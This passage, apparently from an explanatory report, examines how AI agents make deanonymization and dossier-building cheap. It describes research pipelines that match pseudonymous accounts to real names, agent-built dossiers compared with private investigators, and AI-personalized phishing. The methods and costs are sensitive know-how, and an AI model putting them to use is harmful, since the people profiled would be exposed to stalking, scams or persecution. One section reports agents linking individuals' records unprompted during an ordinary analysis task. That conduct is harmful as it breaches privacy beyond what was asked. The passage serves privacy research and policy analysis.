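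There is also a logical objection to treating a collection of lawfully obtained facts as private. In June 1989, three months after the Medico ruling, the Supreme Court overturned a damages award against a Florida newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name. The name was true, and the newspaper had obtained it lawfully because the police had released it by mistake. If a newspaper may publish one such fact, it is hard to see why it could not publish two, or to say how many would make the collection private.

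Supporters of the mosaic theory can answer that the harm comes from the whole collection, even if no single fact in it is harmful. But judges then have to decide how much is too much, and in *Carpenter* the Supreme Court drew the line at seven days without explaining why six would be different. The objection is strongest against laws that would punish people for combining public facts. It has less force against the Medico ruling, which only let the FBI withhold its compiled record and left reporters free to gather the public records themselves.

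### Cheap records before AI agents

The effort judges described was already shrinking while they were developing these ideas. Court files had been open in principle, but a visitor had to go to the courthouse and ask a clerk to fetch them from a back room. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* warned that putting them online would upset the balance between access and privacy that paper files had kept. People involved in a court case usually have to hand over personal details, and the files can include statements from victims and witnesses.

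American counties put such records online anyway. Computerwoche's *Counties post personal data in documents* describes a campaigner named Ostergren who spent three and a half years looking through county websites. She printed more than 17,000 records containing Social Security numbers, mothers' maiden names or children's names. Banks often used the first two to check a customer's identity. Another critic, Bloys, said the records "were safe in the courthouse for 160 years," rejecting the argument that nothing had changed because the paper versions had always been public.

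Data brokers then made even the searching unnecessary. In 2023, researchers at Duke University led by Justin Sherman bought records on named American military personnel, including details of their health, finances and religion, for as little as 12 cents each. The researchers made some of the purchases through a website with an Asian address, which showed that brokers would sell to a buyer who appeared to be foreign. But the brokers sold lists, so a buyer who wanted one particular officer's record could not be sure of getting it.

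*People-search sites* are brokers that serve that buyer. A visitor types in a name, and the site shows home addresses, phone numbers and relatives, free or for a small fee.

In June 2025 Vance Boelter, posing as a police officer, killed Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. He also shot and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. In his car, the FBI found notebooks containing the names of more than 45 state and federal officials and a list of 11 data brokers. He had noted which sites were free and how much information each needed to show a result, according to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025). 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* reported that Hortman's home address was next to her name.

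Accounts differ on whether Boelter got the addresses from these sites. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that, according to the court documents, he had used them. The Minnesota Star Tribune said this was unclear because he might have found the addresses through state-affiliated sources instead. Boelter pleaded guilty to federal charges in June 2026 in a deal that spared him a possible death sentence, the Associated Press reported in *Man pleads guilty to killing a top Minnesota Democrat and her husband* (2026). In July 2026, a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years, WTOP News reported in *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman sentenced to life* (2026).

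Even if he never used the sites, the list shows that someone planning a murder had studied them as a way to find his victims. Looking up a legislator's address took minutes and needed no AI agent. Agents matter more when the attacker does not yet know the person's name. Some governments have responded to brokers by passing deletion laws.

### Two hours of location data

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court again considered how much effort surveillance takes. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union, the police got a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to search its records for every phone that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The records showed 19 devices near the credit union. The police first asked for more data on all 19, and narrowed their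 request only because Google insisted. They eventually got three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

The Court held by six votes to three that obtaining his location was a search, although the data covered only about two hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the police could now reconstruct anyone's movements "with no real effort", and that a two-hour limit did not help if they could choose any two hours from a complete record. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough. Google had already changed its system in July 2025 to keep the records on users' own phones, and says it can no longer answer such requests.

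*Chatrie* makes the mosaic theory less important for location data, since a court no longer needs to ask how many pieces the police collected. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling may end the theory in practice. But the argument about how much effort surveillance takes survived. Alito complained in dissent that all that now mattered was whether a technology unknown in an earlier age let the police get location information easily. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked why tracking a man digitally for two hours should be a search when an officer could follow him for two hours without a warrant. Gorsuch would have protected the records as Chatrie's own property.

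Gorsuch also asked whether a "reasonable expectation of privacy", the test the Court applies, means what people actually expect or what they ought to be able to expect. If it means what people actually expect, protection based on effort could disappear once everybody knows that an AI agent can combine scattered posts in minutes. When the Court ruled in 2001 that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search, it mentioned that such devices were not in general public use, whereas AI agents already are.

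The holding in *Chatrie* covers location records that police obtain from a company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts disputes over other searches of large databases, such as orders to name everyone who typed a certain phrase into Google. An officer who told an AI agent to read years of public forum posts would raise a different problem, because the officer would not be demanding anything from a company. The old rule that police may look at whatever the public can see suggests this is lawful, while *Carpenter*'s reasoning about cost suggests it might not be. Either way, the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it would not protect the forum poster from her former husband.

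## Experiments on identifying people behind pseudonymous accounts

In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that about 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth, so a record containing those three facts can identify a person without a name. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) count this among the classic results on deanonymization, along with an attack by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov on film ratings. Netflix had published its subscribers' ratings, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that subscriber's whole record. They also matched records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their program gave extra weight to obscure films because fewer people had rated them.

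Both methods need data in tables, which ordinary forum posts do not provide. In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text. But a profile such as "nurse, thirties, lives in Portland" fits many people. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du and colleagues had AI agents build fuller profiles from users' activity, then measured how many people on LinkedIn still matched. A person had to search LinkedIn by hand, so the last step, from a profile to a name, was not automated.

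### An agent with access to the web

Lermen and colleagues gave that last step to an agent as well. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had identified themselves in their profiles. A language model deleted the names, web links and other direct identifiers. The agent received what remained and could search the web.

It correctly named 226 of the 338 users, gave a wrong name for about 25, and gave no name for the other 87 or so, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that a skilled investigator would have needed hours for each person.

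They also tested the agent on two small groups of Reddit users. One was 25 people who wrote about academic subjects under usernames that contained their real names. With the usernames hidden, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. The other was 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their résumés. The agent named only 9 correctly and 1 wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 26. After direct identifiers were removed, many of these people's posts covered only general software topics and didn't mention an employer or a project.

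The groups are too small for precise comparisons, but the gap between 52% and 25% suggests that success depends heavily on what people write about. The home-brewing poster, who mentioned her hospital's shifts and the bridge she drives over, probably revealed more than most people asking for career advice.

### Matching two collections of accounts

An agent that searches the web investigates one person at a time. To investigate larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues designed a four-stage method that compares two collections of profiles.

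First, in the *extract* stage, a language model condenses everything a person has posted into a short profile. The *search* stage turns each profile into a list of numbers, and profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can then quickly find the candidates closest to the target, even among tens of thousands. In the *reason* stage, a language model compares those few candidates with the target and picks one, or none. The *calibrate* stage ranks the guesses by confidence, so that an attacker can keep only the surest ones.

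Reading is the most demanding step, and the search makes it practical by narrowing the profiles to a handful of candidates for the model to read. A human investigator works in much the same way but cannot skim 89,000 profiles first.

In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's Hacker News account among about 89,000. At 99% precision, the full method found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%, or about one person. The search stage without the reasoning found 4.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from having a model read and judge the candidates. The result also depends on the set-up, since the researchers' test of different pool sizes gave 33.0% with the same number of candidates and the same precision.

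The comparison with the Netflix attack is a little unfair to the older method, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for tables of ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared that method with AI agents on the original Netflix data in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They hid the targets among 1,000 subscribers and added errors to the ratings and dates the attacker knew. With eight known ratings, the older method found about 98% of the targets, while agents running on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 found 99% and 97%. With only two ratings, the older method found 56 to 60%, GPT-5 found 79% and Claude 4.5 found 53%.

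So AI is at most moderately better at matching tables. Its large advantage is with ordinary writing, which the older method could not use until someone turned it into a table. Even with the Netflix data, the agents saved a good deal of skilled work, because they needed only general instructions in plain English, while Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent and tune a method.

### How many candidates, and how many posts

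Finding somebody gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only slowly. At 90% precision, the method of Lermen and colleagues found 68.3% of its LinkedIn targets among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. They summarized the trend with a simple formula, in which *N* is the number of candidates:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore costs about nine percentage points. For a million candidates, the formula gives about 45%.

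News coverage has quoted a 35% match rate among a million candidates, a figure extrapolated from a different experiment by the same researchers. They split each Reddit user's comments into an older and a newer half, removed a year's comments from the middle, and tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. The method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Extending the trend at 90% precision to a million candidates gives 35%.

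Both figures are extrapolations. The LinkedIn estimate extends to about 11 times the largest pool tested, and the Reddit estimate to 100 times. The researchers call the Reddit projection coarse and warn of large margins of error. Still, both projections contradict the idea that a site's large number of users is enough to keep a person safe.

The amount a person has posted makes a bigger difference. In another experiment, the researchers studied 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the largest forum and in the smaller ones as separate accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only the opinions about films. At 90% precision, the share of people they could match rose steeply with the number of films a person had mentioned in both places.

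| Films mentioned in both places | People | Matched at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Nearly half of these people had only one film in common between their two sets of posts, and the method rarely identified them. It identified about half of the few who had ten or more in common, using only their opinions about films. Real accounts also contain remarks about work, family and places, which this test excluded.

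### Wrong names

A method with 90% precision can still make many mistakes. Suppose someone investigates 100,000 accounts, each belonging to a person in the pool of candidates. At 55% recall and 90% precision, the investigator would name the right person for 55,000 accounts and the wrong person for about 6,100. The remaining accounts, about 38,900, would stay unnamed.

If the investigator adds 400,000 accounts whose owners are not in the pool, and the method wrongly matches 3% of them to people in the pool, the list gains 12,000 wrong names and precision falls to 75%. A scammer who sends a personal message to all 73,000 people on the list loses little from the mistakes, but a government looking for dissidents could arrest thousands of people over posts they never wrote.

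Lermen and colleagues studied this problem by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no match among the candidates. They report that versions of their method without the final ranking reached a recall of about 9% at 90% precision, even when they assumed that only one account in 10,000 had a match. This would be remarkable, because matches on most of the internet are probably closer to being that rare than to being as common as in the main tests.

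The evidence for it is thin, though. Out of a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the method would name 9 of those correctly. To keep precision at 90%, it could make only one mistake among the other 999,900. A test on 5,000 accounts is too small to establish an error rate that low. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate might be one in 2,000, in which case it would produce about 500 wrong names along with the 9 right ones.

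### How much the test accounts resemble real ones

People who link to their LinkedIn page from their Hacker News profile are not trying to hide, so they may write more freely about their jobs than someone who depends on a pseudonym. That would make them easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but researchers can only score an attack on people whose identities are known, which excludes anyone who has hidden successfully.

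The artificial anonymization also left many details in place. The researchers removed personal websites, usernames from other sites and anything else that would lead straight to the person in a search. They kept the names of colleagues, local businesses and institutions, reasoning that each leads to somebody or something else. A careful whistleblower would probably have avoided naming a colleague.

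Splitting one account in two is also an imperfect test of whether someone's separate accounts can be linked, because both halves come from a person who was using the same site under the same name and had no reason to behave differently. Somebody who opens a second account for private matters may avoid their usual subjects. The test that split accounts by date required at least 200 comments over at least three years, so it is weak evidence about people who post occasionally.

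Some of the experiments' design choices made identification harder. The film test used only information about films, and the methods relied mainly on what people said and made little use of writing style. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

Another possible objection is that the models had seen the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training and memorized them. Lermen and colleagues reply that giving the models more time to reason improved the results, which memorization alone would not explain. They add that a model that had memorized information about a person would threaten that person's privacy anyway.

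A method that identifies people from one type of text may fail on another. The same researchers cite a 2024 study in which language models often recognized people from altered Wikipedia articles but struggled with anonymized court decisions. The best check on the experiments is therefore material that someone else anonymized and published for other reasons.

### Interviews with scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The interviewer first asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project, and they often gave more detail in response to follow-up questions.

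*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested how well the anonymization worked. A language model picked out 24 interviews in which the scientist mentioned published work, and an agent then searched the web for the publications. It matched seven interviews to publications with high confidence. Li checked these matches by hand and accepted six. That is 25% of the interviews searched and about 5% of all the scientists. Each search took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

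Finding the publication does not always reveal who gave the interview. Some of the works were theses, which have one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees. Even so, a match could have unpleasant consequences, because some participants had admitted doubts about their technical skills, criticized their colleagues, or described uses of AI that their employers might not allow.

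Li told Anthropic about the results within a day of the release and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to publication and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the deletions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li pointed out that the full consent process was not public, and that the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

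Other researchers then repeated the experiment. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists at a precision of 82%, which implies that they also named two people incorrectly. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identities using a different agent, but could not tell whether these were the same six people, because neither group publishes names. Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%.

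Nobody outside Anthropic has the list of participants, so these counts depend on the researchers' judgment. Wen and Li's first search produced 124 confident answers, but 60 were pages about the interview collection itself. Wen and Li accepted a name only if at least three of four separate searches produced it. This rule removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that an agent repeats across searches.

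To get round the missing answers, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews, each based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people. If the attacker kept only the guesses that the model rated as highly confident, precision rose to 89% to 97% for the six strongest set-ups.

The gap between 48% and 3.4% is partly due to the strict rule for accepting a match in the real interviews, and probably also to who the people were. The artificial interviews describe journalists, filmmakers, company founders and others with a public presence, and Wen and Li warn against applying the percentage to the general population. Even within this group, the set-ups on average confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together usually fit only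 one person, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

The agents had more trouble finding a page that named the right person than recognizing that person once they found one. When such a page appeared in the search results, they identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found one for only 53% of the interviews. The home-brewing poster's anonymity may therefore depend largely on whether her hospital lists its staff online or a local newspaper reports her sister's wedding.

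### Search histories and conversations with chatbots

Ko and colleagues also re-examined the AOL searches from 2006. They excluded people who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 search histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers confirmed ten of them from public sources.

They had picked histories that looked promising, so ten out of 40 is weak evidence about the average AOL user. But it does show that people who escaped notice in 2006 could still be identified later.

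The same team also tested the agent on ChatGPT conversations, after masking names, email addresses and similar details. From 30 conversations that touched on private matters, the agent identified one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. Most of the others narrowed the possibilities only to a broad set of people. This is much weaker evidence than the scientists' interviews provide, and it suggests that many everyday conversations do not contain enough information to identify anyone.

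An agent can also identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues invented pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one with names or customer numbers, and included a single person in both. They then asked agents an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70 to 80% of these cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. An agent could therefore reveal someone's identity to an analyst who only wanted an answer to the business question.

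### One text and no search

In Wen and Li's experiment, three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the artificial interviews without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's work. One test set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorized them. One of the researchers, a former chair of the conference, ran these tests alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

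Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The conference had published a list of most of its reviewers, which an attacker could use to improve on that result. When the researchers added the list, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose to 76%. The maximum possible with the list was 84%.

The model relied on more than knowledge of who works on a topic. In a smaller test on 34 recent papers about language technology, Claude Opus 5.5 received a few keywords and named researchers who work on the subject, and it included one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. That rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model read the full text and had to name an author.

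On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the correct username 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. A username is not a real name, but this ability could threaten people who keep a second account for private matters, because a model with information about the main account might link the two.

Success depended on the model's prior knowledge of the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% by those with one to 50 posts, and 2% by those with none. The researchers also asked the model how familiar it was with each username. When it reported no familiarity, it named the right user in all five attempts for only 0.4% of comments.

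Fable 5.2's answers were right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was 25% or more, so an attacker could use that confidence to pick out the reliable answers without checking any of them.

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper described being identified from her writing. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized her from unpublished drafts, high school work and types of writing she had never published. She has written a great deal under her own name, which makes her easy to identify.

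A model trained on the home-brewing poster's forum might recognize her style and produce her username, but it cannot recall a link between that username and her real name if nobody has written one down. An agent would still have to search for the hospital, the bridge and the wedding, which would cost a few dollars. Her risk would be greater if she had also written a lot under her own name, because a model could then name her from one anonymous post without a search.

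## Experiments on compiling personal profiles from open sources

Someone who already knows a person's name doesn't need to deanonymize them and can start compiling records about them right away. The man whose house a burglar hoped to find empty was never anonymous, and was safe only because nobody had a good enough reason to compile the scattered records about him. Several research teams have now measured how much an AI agent can find out in such cases and what it costs. Paleka and colleagues published the most direct comparison with human professionals on 1 December 2026.

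### Dossiers on volunteers

Paleka and colleagues built an agent that investigates one person and writes a dossier. After an ethics review, they ran it on about 140 people who had agreed to take part. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) describes the set-up in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (roughly, "The internet remembers everything, and AI knows where to look. The era of digital anonymity is ending"). The agent received a person's name and enough information to distinguish them from others with the same name. It could use social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, but no closed government or company systems.

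The commercial databases included services that search data from past leaks. So an "open" source in this experiment was any source the public could query, sometimes for a fee, and some of the material was available only because someone had stolen it or failed to protect it.

The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 to produce. Of the 140 or so volunteers, 89 read theirs to the end and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of how long a person would need to produce something similar was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. 爱范儿 calculates that 30 hours would cost about $2,200 at the rates of the professional investigators in the study, or 22 times what the agent cost.

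The 30 hours are a guess, and most of the volunteers had probably never investigated anyone. They could better judge whether a statement about them was true and whether they had expected a stranger to find it. One volunteer commented that a timeline of two overlapping relationships revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". Another had not expected the agent to connect her to her father, a colonel, because "neither of us ever wrote this publicly". Other dossiers contained a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere online, a father's disappearance that most of the volunteer's friends did not know about, and a relative's stay in a psychiatric institution. The agent also found some volunteers' pseudonymous accounts. Lermen and colleagues studied the reverse problem, identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account.

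The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. About 80% reported at least one more extreme finding, though news reports differ on what that meant. Antipov describes it as a fact the volunteer considered extremely hard to find, and 爱范儿 as one that shocked the volunteer. A fact can be shocking even if it was easy to find. Of the volunteers, 27% thought the information could do serious harm if it got out.

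### The agent and the private investigators

To replace guesses with a measurement, Paleka and colleagues hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services.

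| | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | about $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7 |

The claim that the agent matched professionals at an eighteenth of the cost comes from the first two rows. With the larger budget, the agent got about three more correct answers per volunteer for an extra $54, or nearly $19 each. Easy facts therefore became very cheap to find, while harder ones cost about eight times as much, though still less than half as much as an investigator's average answer. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators had managed to answer.

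With only seven volunteers, each accounting for about a seventh of the questions, one person with an unusually full or empty online record could shift a score by several percentage points. Three investigators are also too few to represent a profession in which skill probably varies widely.

The researchers acknowledge that the rules put the investigators at a disadvantage. They could not interview anybody, visit a place or use certain records that exist only offline, all of which clients pay investigators to do. A neighbour may know when somebody moved out even if no website records it. The comparison therefore covers only the investigators' desk work. They were free to use AI for that work, so the saving might be larger when compared with a professional working without it.

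The $16 pays only for running the agent. A cautious client would want someone to check the answers. An hour of an investigator's time would raise the total to $88, which is still less than a third of what the investigators cost.

The difference between $284 and $16 would seldom decide whether somebody investigated a single target, because a person with a serious grudge might pay either. It matters far more to anyone with a long list of targets. At 30 hours each, dossiers on 100,000 people would take three million hours, enough to occupy 1,500 investigators for a year at a cost of over $200 million. At $100 each, they would cost $10 million, with no investigators to recruit or supervise. This is why Paleka and colleagues warn about governments in particular.

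### Small errors in long documents

Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. In 20 dossiers that were examined more closely, about 3% of the statements were false, and roughly another 2% could not be confidently judged true or false.

These figures are compatible with an accuracy score of 8.2 out of 10 because the dossiers were so long. If each statement independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier of about 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing an error, and 12,800 words probably contain many more statements than that. A reader who checked ten statements at random would find all ten correct about three times in four, and might reasonably conclude that the rest could be trusted.

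Some of the errors were harmless. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family's cat, which had its own Facebook page, for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, a claim the volunteer said could ruin a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements that the study assessed could do significant harm. A hypothetical dossier with 300 statements would contain nine false ones, about one of which could seriously hurt somebody.

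An employer who ordered such a dossier on a job applicant could not tell which statement was wrong. The applicant would recognize the error immediately but might never see the dossier. Human investigators also make mistakes, and the study's published figures do not show whether the professionals would have made fewer in a document of that length.

### Cheaper profiles and how researchers checked them

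A less thorough profile costs far less than $100. *Profiling for Pennies*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a system called IcebergExplorer that produced a profile in less than ten minutes for less than $3, with more than 90% of the facts correct. They report that the system did better than human analysts.

The name refers to how Chen and colleagues sort personal information by the work it takes to uncover. At the tip are facts that a web page states outright, such as an email address. Below the surface are facts that a single text implies, such as the approximate age of somebody who remembers watching a certain television series after school. The deepest layer consists of conclusions that somebody can draw only by combining several sources. The researchers also asked people how invasive they found each type, and the answers supported this order. Ordinary search engines were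 always good at finding the tip. The deeper layers took reading and judgment to uncover, so attacker effort protected them the most, and they have lost the most protection.

The 90% cannot be compared directly with the 78% that Paleka's agent scored. Chen and colleagues measured how many of the reported facts were true, which is a form of precision. The 88 questions came closer to measuring recall, because the agent lost marks for everything it failed to find. A profile that correctly listed only a woman's employer and degree would have perfect precision but be of little use to a stalker, so Chen and colleagues also measured the number of facts and their sensitivity.

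In the scenario, a stranger starts with a full name and an affiliation from a site such as Google Scholar, which lists researchers' publications. This is a convenient way to start investigating academics, because their employers publish a lot about them. A plumber with the same number of friends and relatives might be much harder to investigate.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* measures how much a reader can learn about people from their posts when their names are unknown. Its system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four language-model agents. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions. This division imitates the way police profile unknown offenders. In one example, a Reddit user choosing a car worried about fitting into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car, which revealed something about his height.

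*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* reports tests of AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each, and 220 Twitter users. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 personal details per Reddit user after the researchers discarded those with the lowest confidence scores. Two of the researchers independently checked a random sample of 1,000 details and counted a detail as correct only if both agreed. They judged every sampled detail with a confidence score of four or five out of five correct, and details with those scores made up over 98% of everything AutoProfiler had inferred.

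Perfect accuracy on that test shows only that the details matched what the Reddit users had written, because the users were pseudonymous and the checkers had nothing else to compare against. If a man of 50 had pretended for years to be 30, AutoProfiler and both checkers would have agreed on the wrong age. The Twitter test was a better check of truth because it used verified public figures and others whose details the researchers could look up elsewhere. Paleka's study was more demanding still, because its volunteers knew facts about themselves that no website recorded.

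AutoProfiler worked more than 120 times faster than human profilers at less than a fiftieth of the cost, a larger saving than the eighteenfold one in Paleka's study. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because reading one person's posts depends almost entirely on human attention, while paid databases already automate some of an investigator's work. The studies also used different models and different human workers, so there is no reason to expect the two ratios to match.

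People also encounter this kind of profiling without a specially built agent. Chen and colleagues analysed the reaction to a case where AI search tools had gathered information about students without their permission. The social media post about it drew over 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, and many commenters said they felt helpless. The researchers also examined ten large social media platforms with built-in AI search or chatbots, and half stated explicitly that they used people's published posts in this way. In some incidents, an AI service still showed a profile, including a phone number, after the person had deleted the original post. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms concerned. Two asked for details, and only one indicated that it planned to address them.

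### From a profile to a phishing message

A scammer can use a profile much shorter than 12,800 words. Heiding and colleagues, whose estimate of phishing profits appeared earlier, tested how well shorter profiles work. Their tool searched the web for information about each target, summarized it, and used the summary to write a personalized phishing email.

The tool gathered accurate and useful information for 88% of the targets and produced a wrong profile for 4%. The remaining 8% fell in between, presumably because the tool found little that would help to write a convincing message. The researchers then compared four kinds of email on a total of 101 people. Of those who received an ordinary, impersonal phishing email, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts had researched and written and for fully automated ones. When a person corrected the AI's work before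 sending it, 56% clicked.

The experiment divided 101 people into four groups of about 25, so a click rate of 54% in one group is consistent with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. The experiment clearly shows that the automated emails did better than the impersonal ones, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. Clicking a link is also only the first step, since some people who click will notice the fraud before they type in a password.

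The increase from 12% to 54% is 4.5-fold, the same improvement that Herley cited from a much older experiment on personalized phishing. Personal details seem about as persuasive as they were then, but collecting them now takes less effort, and a scammer loses little when a profile is wrong.

The price of a profile still determines which attacks are worthwhile. If a good message requires a $3 profile, and one extra recipient in 200 hands over money as a result, the research costs $600 per extra victim. That would be worthwhile for someone emptying retirement accounts, but not for someone selling fake concert tickets. A $100 profile would make sense only if the attacker already had reason to think the victim was rich, or wanted something other than money.

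### Journalists and other legitimate investigators

Investigative reporters face the same shortage of time. BBC Eye, a BBC documentary team, wanted to examine a growing nationalist vigilante movement in Russia, which had left a large amount of material on social media. The team's account, the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*, describes Haystack, a group of agents that searched some ten thousand posts for relevant ones. The team consisted of open-source investigation specialists and reporters who knew Russia, and people supervised the agents.

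The journalists say that agents can do work for which they "might otherwise not have the time". At half a minute per post, one person would need more than 80 hours to read ten thousand posts, before the reporting began. A newsroom might well decide that a story was not worth two weeks of a specialist's time, and then the effort of reading so many posts would have protected the vigilantes, as it did the home-brewing poster.

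Mistakes are less dangerous in this use than in the volunteer experiments. Haystack helped choose what the journalists should look at, and a reporter can read a selected post before relying on it. A false lead wastes some time, whereas someone may believe a false statement in a finished dossier without checking it. Relevant posts that the agents overlook are a bigger problem, because a reporter who never sees them cannot correct the omission.

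Research institutions also have a use for dossiers. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* tested an agent that collects a scholar's publications, grants and other records to describe the practical effects of their research. Scholars generally want this work noticed, and a reviewer can compare the summary with the scholar's official pages.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could also run such a system on themselves to find out what a stranger could learn. The home-brewing poster might discover that her sister's wedding page was the weak point and ask her sister to make it private. But the system needs only a name and an affiliation to start, so somebody investigating the poster could claim to be her.

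The volunteers in Paleka's study had seen the quality of the dossiers and knew how it felt to be the subject of one. When asked what AI assistants should do with requests to profile a person, 42% said the assistants should usually refuse and 14% said they should usually help. The other 44% chose neither, which is understandable because a reporter and a vigilante investigating each other would type much the same request.

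### People whom volunteer studies miss

Researchers need the subject's cooperation to check a dossier's accuracy, and this affects who takes part. About 50 of the 140 people whom Paleka's agent profiled did not complete the questionnaire. A dossier takes most of an hour to read, so many may have been too busy. Others may have found theirs too dull or too upsetting to finish, and the average scores could be too high or too low depending on which was more common.

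The dossiers averaged 12,800 words, which also suggests that most volunteers had left a good deal online. AutoProfiler's Reddit users were even more exposed, with hundreds of posts each. These results don't show how much an agent would find about a retired bus driver who has never had a social media account. He would probably be safer, because an agent can only report what someone has recorded, but he doesn't control all of the records. Chen and colleagues point out that schools, employers and clubs publish facts about people for ordinary reasons and seldom want to take them down. Antipov also mentions information that volunteers' relatives and acquaintances had posted. The bus driver's exposure may depend mainly on what his grandchildren post.

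Paleka's agent started with enough information to rule out namesakes. A former husband would have that information, but someone who had only seen a common name in a newspaper article would not, and the agent might then produce a good dossier on the wrong person. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), which tested dossiers on scholars, treats identifying the right person as the most important step, because a wrong identity at the start carries over into every publication, grant and summary that follows. The 3% error rate among statements therefore applies only when the agent has found the right person. If it chose the wrong namesake for one name in ten, a buyer of 1,000 dossiers would receive 100 about the wrong people, and checking the individual facts against their sources would not reveal the mistake.

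The studies provide the least evidence about people who are hiding. Paleka and colleagues ran a test with one volunteer, who planted false clues online, including a paper acknowledgement that thanked an invented girlfriend. The agent compared the clues with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the person appeared to be engaging in mild, deliberate obfuscation. According to 爱范儿, only the clue about the girlfriend had any effect, raising the cost of the investigation by 5%.

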